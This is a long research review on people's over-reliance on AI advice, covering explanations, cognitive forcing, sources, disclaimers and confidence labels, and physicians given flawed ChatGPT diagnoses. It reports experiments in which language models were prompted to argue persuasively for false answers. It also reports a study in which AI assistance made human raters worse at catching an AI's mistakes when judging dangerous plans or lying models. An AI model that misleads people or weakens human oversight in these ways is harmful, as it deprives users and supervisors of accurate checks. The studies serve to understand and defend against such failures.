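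Although all the participants had been warned, the share who followed a wrong diagnosis varied widely. It was 21% in the full account of the first training experiment, 74% in the study of missed alarms, 43% among the 42 aided students, and 20.4% among students in the last experiment who had met no earlier failure. The experiments used different versions of the task and prepared participants differently, so none of these figures is a general rate of over-reliance. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable.

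Operators in AutoCAMS also find out when the aid has failed. If an operator accepts a false diagnosis, the warning light is still red after the repair and the operator has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand, so the mistake is clear within about a minute. Many errors in office work produce no such signal. If a person passes on a wrong figure and never hears about it, it looks to them like another correct answer, which is how learned carelessness would develop. Exposure to failures at work may therefore depend on someone revealing the errors, as the experimenter did for the students who trained with missed alarms.

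Trainers would also have to decide how many failures to show. An aid that errs on the first fault and then gives five correct diagnoses has been wrong one time in six, so the students who checked more after an early failure may have judged its reliability sensibly. If the real aid fails once in a thousand cases, the same exercise would make people overestimate the risk. The comparisons between trained and untrained students do not include how often each group rejected correct diagnoses. Such rejections were probably rare in AutoCAMS, since a complete check would usually confirm a correct diagnosis. Where the evidence is incomplete, people who have just seen an aid fail could reject correct answers that they cannot confirm.

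## Explanations, sources and forced first answers

The Berlin students had to look up the evidence themselves. Software designers have mostly tried to save people that work by having the decision aid give reasons with its output. They hope that someone who sees the reasons can spot a bad one. A loan officer whose screen shows only "reject" has to open the file to check the decision. If the screen shows "reject: no regular income", she may remember seeing the applicant's payslips that morning.

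This works only if she reads the reason critically and a wrong answer comes with a reason that looks wrong. Otherwise, the explanation can still sway her, because an answer with reasons looks more competent than one without. People then accept more answers, both right and wrong.

### Explanations that raised acceptance

Early experiments seemed to support the hope, since people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, even if they couldn't recognise any of its mistakes.

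Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, a task the AI got right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the AI got 65% of these right. Workers earned money for each correct answer. In the review tasks they also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could do by copying the AI.

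One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the recommended answer, even when that answer was wrong.

The explanations did not detectably improve accuracy. On beer reviews, people scored 89% when shown only the AI's confidence figure and 88% when also shown highlights. On both beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the overall scores.

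For book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these particular mistakes themselves. All the workers also learned after each review whether they had answered correctly, so they may have started relying on the AI less after seeing it fail, much as the Berlin students did.

The researchers also tried a display that highlighted evidence for the opposite verdict whenever the AI had low confidence in its recommendation. People followed these recommendations less often but did not become significantly more accurate.

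### Thinking before seeing the answer

If people skim explanations, a designer can try to make them think. This approach is called cognitive forcing, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed it from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, they showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that didn't need it.

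Some workers saw the suggestion and explanation at once. One forcing design made workers answer first and then let them revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third made them click a button to request it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
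| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers on the meals the AI got wrong. But people with no AI did far better on those meals. The three designs did not differ significantly, so some people may have been ready to give up a correct answer even when they answered first.

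Forcing barely changed accuracy over all meals. The AI was right about three quarters of them, and the totals imply that people's accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing made people rely less on correct suggestions. Even so, people lost less of the benefit of correct suggestions than the staff in the hypothetical company course, who accepted right and wrong answers less often by the same amount.

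Workers in the experiment found the forcing designs more complex than the simpler displays, rating them 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but chance could explain both differences. The experiment is often cited as showing that people dislike the designs that protect them. The stronger evidence for this is that trusting or liking the system more correlated with doing worse when it was wrong.

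Forcing also helped some people more than others. Among those who enjoy mental effort, the share who made the best possible replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups got much better at naming the ingredient to remove.

Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises tests of a related idea, in which the AI gives advice without stating the answer. The approach reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down, and it did not reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

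A first answer is useful as a check only if it is reasonably good. About half the workers could find the right ingredient in the difficult photographs unaided, so a disagreement with the AI was some evidence that the AI was wrong. But people often ask a chatbot a question because they have no idea of the answer, and a forced guess then gives them little to compare its reply with.

### One maze, four ways to check it

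Vasconcelos and colleagues thought explanations had not helped in the earlier experiments because using them took about as much effort as doing the task. Reading an explanation of an LSAT answer is about as much work as answering the question, and adding up the AI's estimates for each ingredient is about as much work as judging the meal. They predicted that explanations would help when using them took much less effort than the task itself, and tested this with mazes in five studies involving 731 people.

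Take one of their hard mazes, a grid of 50 by 50 squares with four possible exits, only one of which is correct. The AI recommends exit C, which is wrong. How much work it takes to discover this depends on the display:

- With the recommendation alone, a person has to search for a route, backing out of dead ends until they reach an exit. Checking the answer means solving the maze.
- With a highlighted path, a coloured line runs from the start to exit C. No legal route leads there, so the line must cross a wall somewhere. The person follows it and looks for the crossing.
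- With written directions, the same path appears beside the maze as "left, left, up, right" and so on. The person has to trace every step onto the grid to find the one that goes through a wall.
- With a colour change, the highlighted path turns blue after it crosses the wall, and the person can see the mistake at a glance.

The last three displays all contain the information needed to reject exit C, but some take more work to use than others. Highlighted paths made no detectable difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve anyway, or in medium-sized mazes, where the researchers had expected a benefit. In the hard mazes, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong recommendations. At every size, written directions were no better than no explanation. When the path changed colour, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version.

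People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer perfectly and then finding the correct one earns an average of ten extra cents at the higher rate. At the lower rate it earns an extra fifth of a cent, which is too little to persuade most people to trace a path through 2,500 squares.

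These results support the view that people skip checks partly because checking takes effort, as the inequality in the opening section implies. But they also depend on the fact that the AI's path went through a wall whenever it was wrong, so the explanation always contained a visible and decisive flaw. Few other tasks have this feature. A chatbot's argument for a wrong answer may contain no such flaw, or one that only an expert can see. The participants had also practised with the AI and seen it make mistakes.

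### Reasons written by chatbots

Chatbots explain their answers without being asked, in fluent prose. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One said that the more explanation it gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it". In the experiment that followed, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, and Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but had agreed not to search the web.

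| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave an answer without an explanation, people accepted its mistakes more often than its correct answers, because the truth was usually the less plausible option. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of both. It also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, whether or not Theta was right.

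Some explanations contained evidence that the answer was wrong. Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Those figures put just under half of South Americans in Brazil, so a reader could refute the answer with one division and no outside source. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves in this way, and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations.

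Seven in ten is still high for an answer with a self-contradictory explanation. The comparison is rough, because only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the answers to those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Contradictions are also an unreliable cue, because a developer can make a model's explanations more consistent without making its answers correct.

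What happens when people can't check the answer at all? Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave secondary school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, which are far too hard for most of them. The AI was right half the time. From the accuracy figures, one can work out how many right and wrong answers each group accepted:

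| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right from wrong answers. Their figures don't quite support this, because people who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides. The two groups made different mistakes, with people who saw both sides being more cautious. With 25 people in each group, even the drop from 53% to 47% in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance. Still, showing arguments against an answer is promising, because it gives readers who know little about the subject at least one place to look for a flaw.

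The clearest result in favour of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of every ten. People who saw only ChatGPT's answers replaced 27.5% of the wrong ones with the correct answer. Those who also saw its explanations replaced 47.5%, and they accepted 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% in the answer-only group. The group that saw explanations had an overall accuracy of 72.5%, higher than the AI's 60%. Each group had only 20 people, but the gain in accuracy was too large to attribute to chance.

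Bansal and colleagues found that their LSAT explanations did not help, but the two results may not conflict. Cohen and colleagues gave those same explanations to another group, and they worked less well than ChatGPT's, possibly because a researcher had written them to make a good case for each answer, right or wrong. ChatGPT's arguments for its own mistakes may have been easier to see through. If so, better arguments for wrong answers would remove the benefit.

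Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people had to pick the missing piece of a pattern. In a study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence increased but their accuracy did not (48.8%). Readers can check each step of an LSAT explanation against the text because it uses the same words as the question, but they have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes, much like the written directions through the maze.

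### Sources that people can open

In the Theta experiment, sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten points, more than any other display. Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers. People accepted 76.9% of wrong answers when they had both sources and an explanation, nearly as many as when they had neither.

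Whether to include the explanation depends on how often the AI is right. If people accepted answers at the same rates regardless of the AI's accuracy, sources alone would give the best results up to an accuracy of about 57%. Above that, sources with an explanation would do better, because people would accept more extra right answers than extra wrong ones. A developer who measures only how often users end up with the correct answer would therefore include the explanation, even though it makes users worse at catching mistakes.

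Most participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources also spent about twice as long on the question. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because careful people were more likely to open sources. As in the Berlin experiments, people often answered incorrectly even with the evidence on screen. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, yet nearly two thirds of the people who opened one still got the question wrong.

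Sources can also persuade people who don't read them. Some participants told Kim and colleagues that links made an answer more credible, and others treated missing links as a warning sign. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that chatbots sometimes misrepresent or invent the sources they cite, so a link doesn't guarantee that the answer is supported.

Reading the source carefully does not remove the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Before giving a final answer, they had to judge whether each citation supported the AI's answer, so nobody could skip the evidence entirely. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes but also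 abandoned 23 correct answers.

Nearly all of this was associated with whether physicians thought a citation supported the AI's answer. When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians ended up with the right answer in 76.9% of cases where they thought a citation supported the AI's answer, and in 34.0% where they thought none did. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI's answer, compared with 23 of 25 where they thought none did.

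The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. When most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting citation, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. Relying on citations will still mislead people when the AI is wrong despite a supporting citation, which is when checking matters most. The numbers are small, though, and show only an association. A physician already persuaded by the AI's answer may have read the citation more generously, as some of the Berlin students may have done with their readings.

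### Help for people who supervise AI

The largest recent study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), concerns people whose whole task is to catch an AI's mistakes. It reports 35,613 judgments by 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous, whether a model was lying or whether a factual claim was true. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

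Unassisted groups and Claude Sonnet, one of the two models tested, were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%. But they made different mistakes. On 12.7% of the questions the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues then tested ways of helping raters. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. To discourage blind agreement, the researchers put the candidates in random order and hid the model's preferred answer and its confidence. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

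The total doesn't show this because accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions that Sonnet got right. Out of every 100 questions, the groups gained about five correct answers where Sonnet was also correct and lost between five and six where it was wrong. This is a poor trade for a supervisor, because Sonnet already had the gained answers right, and people would otherwise have caught the errors behind the lost ones.

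The candidates often included a correct answer, but raters still missed it. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying models, and 16% on a set of questions about values and emotional conversations. Showing raters three fluent rationales seems to have given them three things to check instead of one.

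The second method divided the work between Google's Gemini and the rater. Gemini split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit its entries. Gemini then combined the answers or divided the unresolved parts further. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters often had little left to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

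Shi and colleagues call these results "observational condition comparisons, not identified causal effects". They also scored the raters against answers the models gave separately, not against the advice each rater saw. On two sets of questions, the separate models could search the web but the assistants could not, so some raters probably saw worse advice than the answers used for scoring. Results also varied widely between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but the candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. However, corrections fell with both methods, which matches what Bansal and colleagues found in a randomised experiment.

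### Cheaper checks and the look of evidence

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* uses the Theta experiment to distinguish cues that make verification easier from cues that make an answer look more authoritative or complete. This distinction fits the other studies too. A display makes verification easier if a wrong answer would look different in it from a right one, and if seeing the difference takes less work than answering the question unaided.

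| Display | What it takes to find an error | Does it make checking cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| Path that changes colour at a wall | Noticing the colour | Yes |
| Highlighted path | Following a line | Yes, if the maze is hard |
| Accurate, relevant source | Opening it and comparing it with the answer | Yes, for people who do so |
| Argument for the answer | Finding a flaw in it | Only if readers can test its steps, as on some LSAT questions |
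| Arguments for and against | Deciding which is stronger | Possibly; the evidence is thin |
| Several answers with rationales | Testing each rationale | Apparently not |
| Written directions through a maze | Retracing every step | No |

How much a display helps with checking depends on the reader. A link to a study makes checking easier only for readers who open it and know what to look for. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items, trusted wrong chatbot answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

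Another option is for the AI to show its evidence without its conclusion. Shi and colleagues point to an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence this way. People still have to reach their own answer, as with a forced first answer, but checking is easier because they have the evidence in front of them. This design also removes much of the convenience that leads people to use AI, so few products are likely to adopt it for everyday questions.

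## Warnings and reliability labels in chatbots

The displays in the previous section mostly changed how much work a check took. Chatbot makers also try to tell people when to check. The simplest method is a standing disclaimer, such as ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Other signals are specific to each answer, such as a confidence percentage, hesitant wording or highlighting over doubtful words. People can also learn from discovering that a chatbot has told them something false.

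Readers can't use a standing disclaimer to decide which answers to check, because it appears with right and wrong answers alike. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. Someone who reads the disclaimer under all 100 should still put the chance of an error at 10% for each. If a label instead flags 20 of the answers, including 8 of the wrong ones, the chance of an error is 40% for a flagged answer and 2.5% for an unflagged one.

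If a check finds half of all errors and each error found saves an hour, as in the opening section, a flagged answer is worth up to 12 minutes of checking, but an unflagged one is worth only 45 seconds. With the disclaimer alone, the limit is three minutes for every answer. The disclaimer can still help people who underestimate the error rate or forget to check.

### Disclaimers

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three imaginary patients, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who didn't see it.

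The title claims more than the trial can support. The researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so the trial measured how readily students took advice, not whether they caught errors. Even without a warning, students gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier studies, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The estimate is also so imprecise that the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them.

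In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's disclaimer makes a one-sided article less persuasive. They used ChatGPT to write an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. In their first experiment, with 603 Americans, people who read the article agreed more with its claims than people who read an unrelated one. Adding the disclaimer after the article changed neither their agreement with it nor their general trust in AI.

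Another group first read a 174-word explanation of why AI text can be biased or false. Their general trust in AI fell, but the article influenced them about as much as before. In a second experiment, a correction of the article's own claims reduced its influence. So people can become more sceptical of AI in general and still believe the particular AI text they have just read.

The most favourable result for disclaimers comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the study, 400 online workers answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The LSAT advice was right half the time.

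One group saw the advice alone. A second saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify the information. A third saw the advice with the model's low-confidence words highlighted, and a fourth saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it. The table covers the LSAT questions on which a worker's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Advice alone | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer implied |
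|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |

All three devices reduced over-reliance, but highlighting and implied answers also seem to have increased under-reliance, although chance could explain those increases. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two rates. It may have done so by prompting people to reread every argument, since it couldn't have shown them which answers were wrong. A careful reader can check an LSAT argument against the question, but can't check an estimate of hidden jellybeans that way. On the jellybean task, the disclaimer did not detectably help people tell good advice from bad.

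This result may also have been due to chance. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of this ratio across devices, tasks and ways of counting reliance, and only this one passed the usual threshold for significance, by a narrow margin.

### Getting used to the warning

Each worker in the disclaimer group saw the reminder four times. A regular chatbot user may see such a reminder thousands of times, and Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last. They cite alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten, nine in ten of its warnings accompany a correct answer. People who ignore the warning will therefore usually suffer no harm, as in the learned carelessness that the Berlin researchers expected.

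None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether they become habituated to chatbot warnings. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), which collected 52 people's ratings of answers with disclaimers, leaves the effect of repeated exposure to future research. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) already advises developers not to keep repeating vague warnings to regular users, who mostly know about the problem and dislike the wording. The word "Verify" in NASA's simulator had no detectable effect even within a single session, so habituation may not be the main weakness of such notices.

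Bo and colleagues suggest showing a disclaimer only where errors are especially likely. This would reduce false alarms and make the disclaimer a signal about the particular answer.

### Signals that vary with the answer

To make such a signal, a developer must estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. Bo and colleagues used the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word, or part of a word, as it writes. They highlighted words in red if the probability was below about 37%, and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. But a word may have a low probability only because several synonyms would have fitted, rather than because of uncertainty about a fact. The workers knew that the colours marked uncertainty, but not how the researchers had calculated it.

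As the table shows, highlighting made people follow wrong advice 18 percentage points less often, but it also made them follow right advice 14 points less often. Most of the effect therefore looks like general caution. People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw the advice alone.

Hesitant wording is easier to understand, but its effect is hard to predict. In 2024, Kim, Liao and others tested a search engine that introduced answers to medical questions with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to *When Should I Trust This?*, people's reactions depended heavily on how the system phrased its doubt.

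*When Should I Trust This?* goes on to compare several kinds of signal, which it calls factuality indicators. Its researchers, some of them at Meta, first showed mock-ups to eight young AI users. Most preferred a percentage to a label of "high" or "low" confidence, and many wanted to see sources as well. The researchers then built five indicators:

- a "high" or "low" confidence label under the answer
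- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a confidence figure of 85% or 30%
- icons showing the sources
- source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence, such as one saying that plant experts agree

In the experiment, 5,151 American adults each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer, with one of these indicators or none. The answer was about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

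The researchers chose the confidence levels instead of calculating them from a model, and they put "high" and "low" on both right and wrong answers. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a confidence signal that may be misleading, not whether an accurate one helps them. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. An arbitrary label affected their judgement as much as whether the answer was true, though neither effect was large.

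The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right. Among people who had seen a confidence signal, trust in the chatbot fell by 1.4 points on average if the answer was wrong and rose by less than half a point if it was right. The kind of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. But trust fell most when a wrong answer had come with a high-confidence signal, partly because it had started higher. One interviewee said they would be "very mad" at such a mistake and would probably give up AI.

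This reaction gives developers a reason to be careful with high-confidence labels, but only if users find out about the errors. Participants gave their opinions of a screenshot and had no decision to make, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would change what people check or accept.

### Relying on the label

Labels may give people something else to trust. One interviewee said that if a chatbot was very confident, she would assume it had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Others took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it matched its source. Some switched between meanings during the interview. People who think 85% means the answer has already been checked will check less than people who expect about one in seven such answers to be wrong.

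In the NASA simulator, students with a monitoring aid often missed events that it failed to signal. A reliability label is also a monitoring aid, so chatbot users could miss errors that it doesn't flag.

The reply is that nobody checks everything, so a good label helps people find more errors with the checks they have time for. In the example of 100 answers, someone with time for 20 checks would come across two of the ten wrong answers by checking at random, and eight by checking the flagged ones. Even someone who used to check 60 answers at random, and came across six wrong ones, would come across more by checking only the 20 flagged answers.

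But if the label flagged only four of the ten wrong answers, that second person would do worse than before. In general, checking only the flagged answers exposes more errors if the label flags a larger share of the wrong answers than the share of all answers the person would otherwise check. A mediocre label can therefore help people who check almost nothing and harm those who check a lot. A label also has to beat any skill people have at spotting suspicious answers themselves.

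Developers often aim for labels that are well calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the answers marked "85%" are right. To be useful, the labels also have to show different confidence for right and wrong answers. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time could mark every answer "90%" and be perfectly calibrated, but the label would be no more useful than a disclaimer.

Some evidence suggests that informative signals help. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people caught more errors, across three kinds of task, after reading descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. In another study they review, explanations that reflected the model's confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's accuracy. Both results fit the reply better than the highlighting experiment does, but Blanchard and colleagues consider the evidence limited.

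### An assistant that is consistently wrong

The Berlin students checked more after they saw their aid fail. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people also become warier of a chatbot that keeps misleading them. In each of four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. For example, they had to say whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Students in the first two experiments got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

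Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. The instructions served as a standing disclaimer, warning that the advisor might not always be correct and urging participants to think critically. The advisor was a language model prompted to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the last, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers counted how often participants came to agree with it.

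In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the final conversation, the assistant persuaded 95% of them if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The last group was mostly persuaded despite rating the assistant's reliability at an average of only 2.5 out of 7.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students, but nobody told them the correct answers. The assistant persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of students in the three groups. Four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to these rates.

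The students felt unsure about these final questions, and in the first two experiments the assistant's final answer was sometimes right, so changing one's mind was not always a mistake. The third experiment was a harder test of over-reliance. The researchers picked a final question that each of the 420 participants had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half the participants talked with the assistant, while the rest saw only a hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

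| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no answers revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no answers revealed | 19% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of people gave up a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint, so the assistant's arguments more than doubled the rate of these errors. But a good record made people more receptive to both hints and conversations, which suggests that they were mainly learning whether the source was reliable and did not need rapport with the assistant to do so.

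Feedback made people less likely to accept falsehoods from the bad assistant but more likely to accept them from the good one. Among people whose assistant had been right four times, 67% of those who knew its record accepted its first falsehood, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Jones and colleagues did not plan this comparison, but chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Confirmed successes seem to have increased reliance here, although the researchers emphasise that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained, which fits most of their results. If so, people could be especially likely to miss the occasional errors of a chatbot they know to be good.

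People without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. In the introductory conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded them of 81% of its true claims but only 48% of its false ones. Yet rejecting a false claim did not make them warier of the assistant later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

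For trainers, this means that using a chatbot that makes mistakes counts as failure exposure only if users find out about them, as the Berlin students did. Otherwise, months of practice may teach users very little about when the chatbot is wrong.

The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisors, again with feedback. Among the 263 people receiving advice, GPT-5 persuaded 90% in the final conversation if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that chance could explain. In the first conversation, before the advisors had any record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while humans persuaded 50%. The humans often knew little about the questions, and their weak explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of having been right.

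All four experiments measured persuasion more than verification. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so they could only question the advisor or rely on what they knew, and they earned nothing extra for correct answers. Deliberately misleading answers may also be more convincing than accidental errors. People might have caught more falsehoods if they'd had a search engine and more at stake, but they would still have needed to decide that an answer was worth checking.

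## Physicians after a 20-hour AI course

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, a misleading chatbot persuaded people who had read only a short warning. Physicians in a Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They were also working in their own field, so they were much better placed to notice a mistake.

### Three wrong recommendations out of six

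Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran the trial from June to August 2025 and describe it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and could choose to read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o on each case.

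The researchers offered half the physicians six unaltered ChatGPT recommendations. For the other half, they put errors into three of the six. The trial's public record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as "subtle yet clinically significant" errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three reviewers scored the answers without knowing which advice each physician had been offered. The scoring plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025) awarded points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against them, choosing the best one and proposing next steps.

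| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences, estimated with a statistical model, are somewhat larger than the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The averages understate the harm done by each error because both groups received the same advice on three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors in the other three cut the rate of correct top diagnoses by about 29 points, or roughly 19 extra wrong diagnoses in 66 attempts.

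About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The errors could mislead only the physicians who read them, so their effect on those physicians was probably larger than the averages suggest. The 70% figure doesn't show how many physicians checked a recommendation against the case notes or a textbook before accepting it.

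### Harm that remains after training

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites the trial as evidence that AI-literacy training "did not eliminate" automation bias. The trial cannot show whether the course reduced that bias, because every participant had taken it. The 14 points measure the harm that remained after training. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, or only five if learning to write good prompts had made the trained physicians more inclined to rely on the answers.

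To measure the effect of the course, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, and then to receive error-free or flawed advice. The Lahore trial had only two of these four groups, because all of its physicians had taken the course.

| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Loss caused by the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points |
| Untrained | ? | ? | ? |

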